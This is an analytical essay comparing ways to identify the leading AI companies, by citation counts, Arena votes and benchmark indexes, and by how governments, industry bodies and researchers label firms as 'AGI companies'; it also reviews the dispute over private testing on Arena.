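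More recent sources differ just as much. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University ran a tracker of companies' AI research. ETO's *OpenAI* page lists 166 AI articles from 2015 to 2025, with about 220,000 citations in total and an average of 1,326 per article, the highest average of any company it covered. COKI's *OpenAI (United States)*, a page from a project on open access to research, gives 55,000 citations for 154 publications up to 2024.

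In ETO's data, about 182,000 of OpenAI's citations go to 34 papers on computer vision, which is surprising for a company known mainly for language models. OpenAI has published some very influential work on images, but an error like the one with AlexNet may also explain part of the total. The number of papers in the top tenth by citations for their year is a measure less sensitive to a single highly cited paper, which counts only once. On that measure, OpenAI falls from first place to 29th, with 85 papers. According to ETO's *Alphabet (including Google)*, Google's parent company ranks first, with 3,374 such papers, but only 19th by citations per article.

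### Is Anthropic among the most-cited companies?

Cottier and colleagues write that Anthropic, founded in 2021, emerged "too recently for our publication metrics". They did not count its papers or citations, so their study cannot support the claim that Anthropic was among the most-cited companies. The claim might still have been true in September 2024.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) has the best later figures. It counts citations to papers on generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) from January 2020 to March 2025. It splits the credit for joint papers, so a company with two of a paper's four authors gets half the citations. The shares below are out of the five companies' combined total.

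| Company | Papers (adjusted) | Citations (adjusted) | Share of the five | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 58.0% | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 14.8% | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 10.5% | 196 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 10.0% | 32 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 6.8% | 131 |

Anthropic ranks last in total citations but third in citations per paper. Its 8,127 citations are a lot for a company less than five years old; New York University had 7,136 in the same data, from more than six times as many papers. Anthropic and OpenAI move ahead of Google DeepMind if only research on safety and reliability is counted.

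Anthropic ranks fifth in the table but may rank lower among all companies, because Strauss and colleagues chose the five companies in advance. Amazon, Nvidia, Tencent or Alibaba could have more citations. The data also omit an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which has 13,000 citations. Including it would raise OpenAI's share to about 23% and lower Anthropic's to 6%. Meta's figure is probably too low, because Strauss and colleagues collected papers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites but not from Meta's.

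They had to use the websites because OpenAlex contained no papers from Anthropic. ETO's tracker page, *Anthropic*, lists only nine AI articles from 2014 to 2024, with about 550 citations in total, and ranks the company 262nd by number of articles. Anthropic appears to do almost no research in standard databases because it publishes most of its work on its own website.

A study of start-ups has the same limitation. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a preprint by John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues on all 317 AI "unicorns", private companies that have been worth more than $1 billion. They found 2,077 papers with a company employee as first or corresponding author. More than half of the companies had none. OpenAI had nearly 40% of the citations, although only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more such papers. The study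 did not count blog posts or technical reports, which many of these companies use to announce their work. It also left out Google, Microsoft and Meta, which are not start-ups.

There is enough evidence to say that Anthropic's papers attract many citations on average. Based on the available figures, the company seems unlikely to be among the leaders in total citations, but this is not certain.

### Companies are publishing less

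Citations can track leadership only if leading companies publish their important work. Google DeepMind, the most-cited of the three, has become more cautious about publishing. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that it had introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The report came from seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who said the aim was to protect the company's lead (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research (Nolan, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, 2026).

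A six-month delay should have little effect on citations, which accumulate over years. The stricter review could have more, because some papers may never appear. The restrictions apply to the research most informative about how to build a leading model, so DeepMind could keep collecting citations for its work in biology or weather forecasting while revealing little about Gemini.

Some data suggest that the decline is wider. Strauss and colleagues found signs that public research fell between 2023 and 2024 across the organisations they studied, most steeply at Google DeepMind. OpenAI's output of AI papers shrank by an average of 11% a year from 2020 to 2023, by ETO's count. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that industry produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 and six of the top 100 of 2024, not counting papers written jointly with universities. The 2024 figure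 may change as citations accumulate, but university papers face the same delay, so it doesn't easily explain why industry's share fell.

AI companies have good commercial reasons to publish less. Nur Ahmed, who studies the AI industry at the University of Arkansas, told a reporter covering the start-up study that drug companies can patent what they publish, whereas AI companies gain little from disclosing a technical advance. The standard example is Google's 2017 Transformer paper. Google patented parts of the technology, but its competitors built products on the paper without paying for it.

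### Where Chinese companies stand

In the 2023 analysis, Chinese companies published many papers, with Huawei ranking fourth and Tencent sixth by number of papers. All of them except SenseTime were well behind Google and Microsoft in citations per author over the whole period. But Tencent rose from fewer than 10 citations per author in 2010–2016 to more than 30 in 2017–2023, about the same as Microsoft.

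Chinese companies are now among the leaders by volume of AI research. The December 2024 ranking in ETO's *Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker* puts Alphabet, Microsoft and IBM first by number of AI articles, followed by Tencent, Huawei and Alibaba. Meta is tenth, and OpenAI and Anthropic are far from the top. Poleg's *Companies Publishing the Most AI Research*, which uses OpenAlex data up to 2025, also finds Alphabet and Microsoft ahead, with several Chinese companies catching up quickly. The Star's *'Basically a Chinese racket'* (2026) found Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Tencent about level with Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Google at a leading AI conference that year.

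Recent citation data mostly cover countries, not companies. Stanford HAI reports that Chinese publications received 20.6% of all AI citations in 2024, compared with 12.6% for American ones. Between 2021 and 2024, the number of Chinese papers among the 100 most cited rose from 33 to 41, while the number of American papers fell from 64 to 46. Universities account for much of this research, so the figures are weak evidence about Tencent or Alibaba. OpenAlex also had no author country for 39% of AI publications in 2024.

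Nobody seems to publish current citation shares that cover American and Chinese companies together. ETO's tracker came closest, but it closed in May 2026 and its data will receive no more updates, according to ETO's *Documentation*.

### Influence without capability

The best argument for using citations is that they record the judgement of outsiders. A developer can advertise its chatbot or announce a large training run, but thousands of other researchers decide whether its papers are worth mentioning. That makes citations well suited to a study of who shaped the field. The innovation counts support this, since Google published many of the ideas behind today's language models and nearly every competitor uses them.

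Citations favour companies in general, even as a measure of influence. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences. From 2018 to 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% with none. Better research could explain part of that difference, but the study also found that industry-funded papers increasingly cite each other, which would raise companies' counts without any wider influence.

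Citations have a more basic flaw as a measure of capability, because a company keeps the credit for a paper even after its authors leave and take their knowledge elsewhere. Noam Shazeer co-wrote the papers behind nine of the 14 innovations that Cottier and colleagues credited to Google, but he left for OpenAI in June 2026, Nolan reports. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, co-wrote the papers behind three of the five innovations credited to OpenAI. Of the 29 named authors of the paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, 13 have left the company. Over the past year, 25% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind went to Anthropic, more than went anywhere else.

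Google, Microsoft, Tencent, Amazon and Baidu are the only companies among the 15 organisations that Stanford HAI shows as leading in highly cited papers. The list omits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so citations alone are an unreliable way to find today's leading developers. OpenAI released 19 notable AI models in 2025, more than any other organisation in Stanford HAI's data, and Google came second with 12.

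## Which companies make the best chatbots, and how is that measured?

Delaney and colleagues' third reason for choosing Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI was that the three "currently seem to have the best chatbot products". Delaney and colleagues cite *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the voting site now called Arena. The paper mainly explains how the site works, and its votes end in January 2024, so it cannot show which chatbots were best in September 2024. Delaney and colleagues presumably looked at the site's live leaderboard, which changes from week to week. Others, including the AI Safety Index, which grades developers on safety, also use the leaderboard to choose companies.

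### How Arena turns votes into ratings

A visitor to Arena types a question and gets answers from two models, which the site picks and labels "Model A" and "Model B". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, a November 2026 paper on Arena's voters, describes the four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a company's reputation cannot influence the choice. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes.

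Ranking models by their percentage of wins would be unfair, because some face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each chatbot one score and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores:

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A computer finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. If A is rated 100 points above B, the exponent is −0.25. Since 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, A's chance of winning is 1 ÷ 1.56, or 64%. If B is also rated 100 points above C, A should beat C 76% of the time, even if Arena has never shown the two together.

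The gaps at the top are much smaller than this. On the text leaderboard for 16–22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seventh with 1503, according to ITHome's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese summary of the rankings. By the formula, Gemini would win 53% of votes between the two.

Giving each model a single score is a simplification. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tested it on Arena's votes and found that it fails when models give similar answers. This could affect companies with several related models on the leaderboard, such as Anthropic.

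### Margins of error, ties and style

Each rating has a confidence interval, which shrinks as the model gets more votes. In early September 2026, ITHome listed Claude Fable 5 at 1507 ± 5 points, with 27,189 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6 at 1505 ± 4, with 72,099. The true ratings could easily be in the opposite order.

Chiang and colleagues therefore proposed a ranking rule that allows ties. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Under this rule, both Claude models rank first, and a model at 1490 ± 4 would rank third if only those two were entirely above it. A "top three" can contain many more than three models, although news reports often rank models by score as if there were no ties.

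The intervals account only for chance variation in the votes, not for voters who prefer an answer for the wrong reasons, such as its length or its headings and bullet points. Arena's style control adds terms for these differences to the Bradley–Terry equation and estimates from the votes how much each one matters. The resulting ratings estimate how often a model would win if both answers had the same style. Style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which uses the same method. Style control cannot correct for unmeasured qualities, such as flattery.

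The text leaderboard also leaves out comparisons in which the models search the web, which Arena rates separately. It therefore tests models answering in a plain chat window, and provides only indirect evidence about the "chatbot products" that Delaney and colleagues had in mind.

### Llama 4 and "The Leaderboard Illusion"

In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and advertised an Arena rating that put one of them, Maverick, in second place. The rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version Meta released. The released version came 32nd when Arena tested it.

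Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported an audit of Arena based on 2 million votes and covering 243 models. The paper discloses that most of its authors worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard. The audit found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4. It also found that Google had tested ten between January and March, while academic laboratories had tested none. A company could publish the score of the version it preferred and withhold the rest.

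A company that privately tests many versions of a model and picks the highest rating can inflate its result even if the versions are equally good, because each rating is partly luck. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

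The paper also simulates the effect of testing more versions, but its results are inconsistent. It reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

A second complaint was that some developers got more data from Arena than others. Developers whose models run through their own servers can collect the questions that Arena's visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of comparisons. The maximum for Reka, a start-up, was 3.3%.

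To test whether Arena data helps, researchers trained versions of a small model with different amounts of it. Raising its share of the training mix from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena questions. Gains on other tasks were limited, which suggests that the data improved the model's fit to Arena voters' preferences more than its general ability.

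Their third complaint was that Arena had, without announcing it, almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models. Nearly two-thirds of these were open models. Bradley–Terry ratings depend on continued comparisons with a fair sample of opponents, so a model's old rating becomes less reliable if Arena stops showing it.

### Arena's reply

The organisers, then called LMArena, accepted some of the recommendations but disputed several findings. Their reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, says that any developer could test several versions if capacity allowed, and that this policy had been public since March 2024. LMArena had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models in 2025, including image models. The organisers estimate that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and say this gain disappears as new votes arrive. *The Leaderboard Illusion*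 based its 100-point figure on a simulation that used an arbitrary spread of scores.

LMArena seems to be right about the simulation, since the gain depends directly on the assumed spread. Its answer to the experiment with identical copies is weaker. The objection was that companies could choose the best result from ordinary noise, and LMArena answers that the difference between the two scores was ordinary noise because their confidence intervals overlapped. The remedy is to collect new votes after release, which LMArena says it does.

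Part of the argument over data was about definitions. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave its own figure of 40.9%. The paper has a similar figure, 8.9%, but it covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's number. LMArena agrees that it shows the best models more often, because visitors prefer them. It correctly notes that the training experiment measured success on ArenaHard, which uses an AI model as the judge instead of human votes.

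In its reply, LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly but did not adopt the critics' main proposals, which were to publish every private score and limit each company to about three versions at a time. LMArena also promised that if a company tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until that model had 2,000 new votes. In September 2026, a new Gemini model on the leaderboard had a similar label, "preliminary".

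Developers still have a strong incentive to optimise for Arena because its scores influence billions of dollars of investment (Willison, 2025, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*). A lead of 10 or 20 points is no larger than the effects in this dispute, so it is poor evidence that one company is ahead of another.

### Benchmark indexes and tests of real work

The main alternative to voting is to combine models' scores on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, has nine benchmarks in four equally weighted groups: knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. About 60% of the index relies on private questions or answers, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the test.

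The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a larger, changing set of benchmarks. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

Both indexes are better than votes for judging difficult work, where voters may not notice a mistake. But companies are good at different things, so an index's ranking depends on which tests its builders choose. In October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese firm Moonshot AI each had a model that led at least one of Artificial Analysis' nine benchmarks. Lee similarly found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall ECI at the time but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

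A model's score also depends on its settings. Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they compute before answering. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the Intelligence Index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which costs ten times as much.

Models with high benchmark scores do not always do well at ordinary jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) attributes this partly to benchmarks favouring tasks that are easy to grade and to developers sometimes training for the test. Epoch AI instead gave models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and graded their work as it would an employee's. In October, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees,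 not even the two in the title, which have the two highest ECI scores.

The research firm SemiAnalysis got a different ranking using GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, despite its poor results in software engineering. The researchers chose fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, so the ranking partly reflects that judgement.

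### Standings in November 2026

These measures disagree about the best model, and the votes also disagree with the others about the leading companies.

| Measure | Leading models, in order |
|---|---|
| Arena text votes, 16–22 November | Gemini 4 Carbon, Argon and Neon (Google), Muse Wonder (Meta) |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 17 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) |
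| Epoch Capabilities Index, November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) and GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) in the top two places |
| GDPx, 26 November | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) |

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists scores of 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 59 for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than its predecessor, which had 57, so its score should be about 62.

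In the week of 9–15 November, ITHome reported that the first eight places on Arena's text leaderboard were held by two models from Google, one from Meta and five from Anthropic. A researcher who took the best three companies from that list would leave out OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was too new to have many votes, but the company's previous model had been out since September.

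Arena's rankings also vary by task. 杨 (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* that Claude Fable 5.2 leads the separate ranking for agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, and that Gemini 4 Argon, second for text, is eleventh there. All of this makes the text votes a weak basis for excluding OpenAI. The two broad indexes support the 2024 study's choice of three companies, though Google's place is less secure than those of the other two.

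### Where to cut the list

Listing the top three models is the wrong way to identify the leading companies, since one company may have made all three. Comparing each company's best model solves that problem, but researchers still have to decide how many companies to include.

One option is to include every company within some number of months of the best. For example, a company is within six months if its best model scores at least as high as the best model available six months ago. This method can be tried with Epoch AI's published ECI scores, which run to mid-June 2026.

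| Company | Best model by mid-June 2026 | ECI (confidence interval) | When any model first scored as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 (158.4–170.3) | April 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 (158.2–169.2) | April 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 (152.5–163.0) | February 2026 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 (151.1–162.4) | December 2025 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 (150.8–160.4) | November 2025 |
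| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 (149.0–159.7) | November 2025 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 (148.6–158.0) | November 2025 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 (146.9–156.9) | August 2025 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 (146.2–155.3) | August 2025 |

On 16 June 2026, a six-month limit would have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta would have missed it by less than 0.2 points. A seven-month limit would have added Meta, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, and a twelve-month limit would have included all nine companies.

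Changing the rule by a month thus more than doubles the list, and the intervals are far too wide to justify treating Google and Meta differently. The largest gap between consecutive scores is the six points between Anthropic and Google, which would have supported a list of two companies in June. By October, Google had nearly closed that gap. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon was level with Claude Fable 5.1, just behind the two leaders.

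DeepSeek is again hard to classify by training compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about a fiftieth of the training compute of Grok 4. It still scores higher (149.7 against 147.1), but it also came out nine months later.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Whether a list includes developers of open-weight models, many of them Chinese, depends largely on how many months behind the leaders it allows a company to be. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in the table, came out in June 2026 with a score that Google had passed seven months earlier. In computer security, Epoch AI estimates a lag of six to seven months, based on Z.ai's later GLM-5.3. A twelve-month limit would include Z.ai on either figure, and a six-month limit would probably exclude it.

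On Artificial Analysis's October 2026 index, the best downloadable models scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, 12 points behind, but Moonshot had not yet released its weights. On the previous version of the index, the best open-weight model trailed by only three points. The new version's harder tests probably explain most of the change.

The size of the gap depends on the task. On a benchmark of scientific research, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 34% and the best downloadable model 13%. In Arena's text votes of late November, Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights are public, was 39 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon, which means Kimi K3 should win about 44% of votes between the two. Moonshot is close to the frontier for everyday conversation, but a list of frontier companies based on scientific or cyber capabilities could reasonably leave it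 out.

### One date or a longer record

Choosing companies by their rank on a single date is risky, as Alibaba's case shows. In the week ending 2 August 2026, its new Qwen3.8-Max came fifth on Arena's text leaderboard with 1496 points, ITHome reported. The four models above it were all Anthropic's, so Alibaba was the second-ranked company that week. Five weeks later, the model was 22nd with 1480 points. Newer competitors had overtaken it, and its own rating had fallen as votes accumulated.

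In version 4.3 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, Anthropic and OpenAI tied at 53, and Meta was third at 48. Google replaced Meta in the top three in September after releasing Gemini 4 Argon, and by 30 September Artificial Analysis was describing Google as "back as one of the top three labs".

Models also don't stay in first place for long. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year from March 2023, but no model since has led for much more than three months. The leader will probably change several times during a study that takes a year to write.

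A researcher could make the list more stable by requiring a company to have been within a set distance of the best for, say, three of the last four quarters. A single lucky or late release would then not be enough to add or remove a company. However, this rule would delay the inclusion of newcomers. It would have excluded DeepSeek in January 2025, when its R1 model was attracting worldwide attention.

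A study of past behaviour should use a record of chatbot performance that covers the same period. The papers that Delaney and colleagues studied go back to January 2022, so how chatbots compared in September 2024 is weak evidence of which companies led when most of those papers appeared.

### Should popularity count?

"Best chatbot products" could also mean the products that most people choose, which would change the list of leading companies. Meta reported a billion monthly users for its AI assistant in May 2025, weeks after the disappointing release of Llama 4. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users that October. Meta had put its assistant inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, so its figure largely reflected how many people already used those apps. Companies also count users differently, and these two figures cover different periods.

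Revenue avoids some of these problems, because people rarely pay for a chatbot they opened by accident. It puts the leading Chinese companies far behind OpenAI and Anthropic. But it underrates companies that give their models away, and it depends on prices and on access to foreign markets.

A study of chatbots' effects on the public should count users, because a mediocre chatbot with a billion users can do more harm through bad medical advice than an excellent one with few users. But popularity adds little to a list of the companies with the most capable models. If a single score combined popularity with quality, a large social network could move up the ranking by offering its chatbot to its existing users.

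### Models that companies have not released

All these rankings leave out stronger models that companies have built but not released. Arena's policy is to publish results only for publicly available models. Epoch AI includes the AI co-mathematician, a Google DeepMind system from May 2026, in its data but marks it "unreleased" and gives it no ECI score.

Public rankings therefore partly measure how quickly companies release their work. A company that spends six months on safety tests, or keeps its best model for its own researchers, will look further behind than it is. Estimates of how far open-weight models lag have the same limitation, because they compare those models with the closed models on sale, not with unreleased models inside the leading laboratories. These estimates probably understate the lead of the top companies, but outsiders cannot tell by how much, or whether they would rank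 those companies in the same order if they could test the unreleased models too.

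## What does it show that others call a firm an "AGI company"?

Delaney and colleagues' remaining reason was that other researchers already called Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI the primary AGI companies. They cite one example, page 3 of *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a survey of experts on how companies trying to build AGI should manage the risks. That page names the three companies but also applies the label to Microsoft and Meta.

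### The survey behind the citation

Schuett and six colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford, invited 92 experts to take a survey, and 51 responded between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Respondents rated up to 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities before release.

Before the first statement, Schuett and colleagues defined AGI labs as organisations with "the stated goal of building AGI", including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They extended the label to Microsoft and Meta because these companies did similar research, such as training very large models. A later question about where respondents worked listed all five companies as examples of AGI labs.

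The experts therefore never voted on which companies belong. The 98% who agreed that AGI labs should commission outside audits of their models were endorsing a practice for a group the researchers had already defined. A vote would also have been awkward, because 25 of the 51 respondents worked at AGI labs. Of the 33 who agreed to be named, 11 gave Google DeepMind as their affiliation and one gave Anthropic.

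The word "primary" comes from Delaney and colleagues; Schuett and colleagues do not apply it to any company. Delaney and colleagues may have been summarising the Schuett abstract, which gives OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as examples of "leading AI companies" with the goal of building AGI. The citation supports only the claim that seven governance researchers in 2023 saw these companies as clear examples of firms pursuing AGI. That gives the three some priority over Microsoft and Meta, which qualified only by extension, but it does not justify leaving those two out.

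*AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023), from the same month, would have been a better source. Schuett used the same definition there and wrote that it "currently includes" OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, mentioning Microsoft and Meta only as other companies to which the recommendations might apply. Schuett therefore listed three AGI labs in this paper and five in the other.

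### Declared aim, activity and reputation

The label mixes three kinds of evidence: what a company says it wants to build, what it does, and what other people believe about it. OpenAI qualifies by its stated aim, Microsoft qualified in the survey by its activity, and Anthropic qualifies largely by reputation. Schuett acknowledges in a footnote that Anthropic did not use the term "AGI" in its public communication and mainly talked about "frontier models" or "transformative AI systems". He includes the company because it "is generally considered to pursue the goal of building AGI", but he cites no source for this.

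The same difficulty comes up in *Who's Involved?*, a list from around the time of GPT-4.5 in early 2025. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, lists eight companies that he says have explicitly stated an intention to develop AGI. But he notes in the entry for Anthropic that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term and has not explicitly said he wants to build AGI. Amodei talks instead about "powerful AI", which Aguirre thinks many people would consider equivalent.

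A rule that counts only companies that say they aim to build "AGI" would exclude Anthropic, which uses the term "powerful AI" but is on nearly every list of frontier companies. A looser rule that accepts "powerful AI" would include it, but researchers would then have to interpret what companies mean. Companies that say "AGI" don't always mean the same thing either. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", while a later OpenAI statement describes it as systems "generally smarter than humans".

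The other seven companies on Aguirre's list are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), Alibaba and DeepSeek. Meta's position has changed most since the 2023 survey, which included it only for its research. Mark Zuckerberg has since said Meta's long-term vision is "to build general intelligence", and the company's AI division is now called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Elon Musk has said xAI's overarching goal is to build "a good AGI".

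Some of the other declarations are weaker. Aguirre quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as confident that the company's methods will bring it "closer to achieving AGI", which could describe either a hope or a plan. For Zhipu, he relies on a newspaper report that it was developing video technology as a path to AGI. But even without the doubtful cases, the rule now includes more than three companies.

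It also includes companies with no leading model. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, is named after its goal, and Magic, which builds coding models, calls its safety policy an "AGI Readiness Policy". Neither is among the nine companies compared earlier on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Announcing an ambition is easy and may help a company attract investors and staff, so a declared aim is poor evidence of capability. It is more useful for choosing companies to include in a study of what developers are trying to build, or of whether their safety plans match their ambitions.

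### Recognition by institutions

Industry bodies and governments also produce lists, each with its own way of deciding which companies to include. The table compares five lists for 11 companies.

| Company | Aguirre's list of declared AGI aims | Frontier Model Forum member | Seoul commitments | Published safety policy, December 2025 | White House commitment, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
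| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Alibaba | Yes | No | No | No | No |
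| DeepSeek | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Meta is on all five lists, so institutional recognition gives no reason to include Anthropic and leave out Meta.

The Frontier Model Forum's members oversee the admission of new companies. Their representatives make up its board, and their fees fund it. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, a company must show that it can "develop or deploy at scale" frontier models, so a firm could qualify by offering another developer's models. It must also publicly acknowledge the risks of frontier AI, have a safety review process that could delay a release, support safety research, and commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years. The six current members are the four founders plus Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024.

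Membership has so many conditions that a company's absence is hard to interpret. SpaceXAI has the largest publicly known training run but is not a member. It may not have applied, may not want to pay, or may fall short on safety. The members are also a poor sample for a study of safety practices, because a company needs some of those practices to join.

The Seoul commitments worked differently: the British and South Korean governments sought them, and each company decided whether to sign. The UK government emphasised that the original 16 signatories came from around the world, including China and the Middle East, so geographical breadth may have counted for as much as technical standing. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records 20 signatories by February 2025. Samsung and IBM signed, as did six of the nine companies compared on the Epoch Capabilities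 Index. The other three, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, did not.

Companies select themselves by publishing a safety policy, but METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, tracks these policies and so decides which documents count. The original version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from August 2024, covers just three companies with detailed policies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Delaney and colleagues chose the same three a month later, so the overlap would have been decent supporting evidence at the time.

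By December 2025, METR counted 12 companies with frontier AI safety policies, adding Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The policies vary a lot, and only nine define capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the company would add protections. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* page leaves out IBM, which only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on devices. METR has also drafted a sample framework for "pre-frontier" AI, so a company can sensibly have a safety policy without being at the frontier.

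The newest of these lists comes from a meeting that President Trump convened in September 2026. Tom's Hardware reports in *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* that Trump signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, and with Greg Brockman for OpenAI. This list includes SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, which are not in the Frontier Model Forum, and leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, which are.

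However, the three companies in the 2024 study, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, now plan to launch a safety standards body without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, according to Stan's (2026) *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The plan is new evidence that these companies see each other as peers, although they selected themselves for the group.

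### Is the label circular?

The main objection to relying on other people's usage is that they may be relying on each other. Schuett included Anthropic because people generally considered it an AGI lab. Delaney and colleagues then cited a survey he led as evidence of how researchers use the label, and a later study could cite Delaney and colleagues. Citations can accumulate this way without anyone checking which companies are leading.

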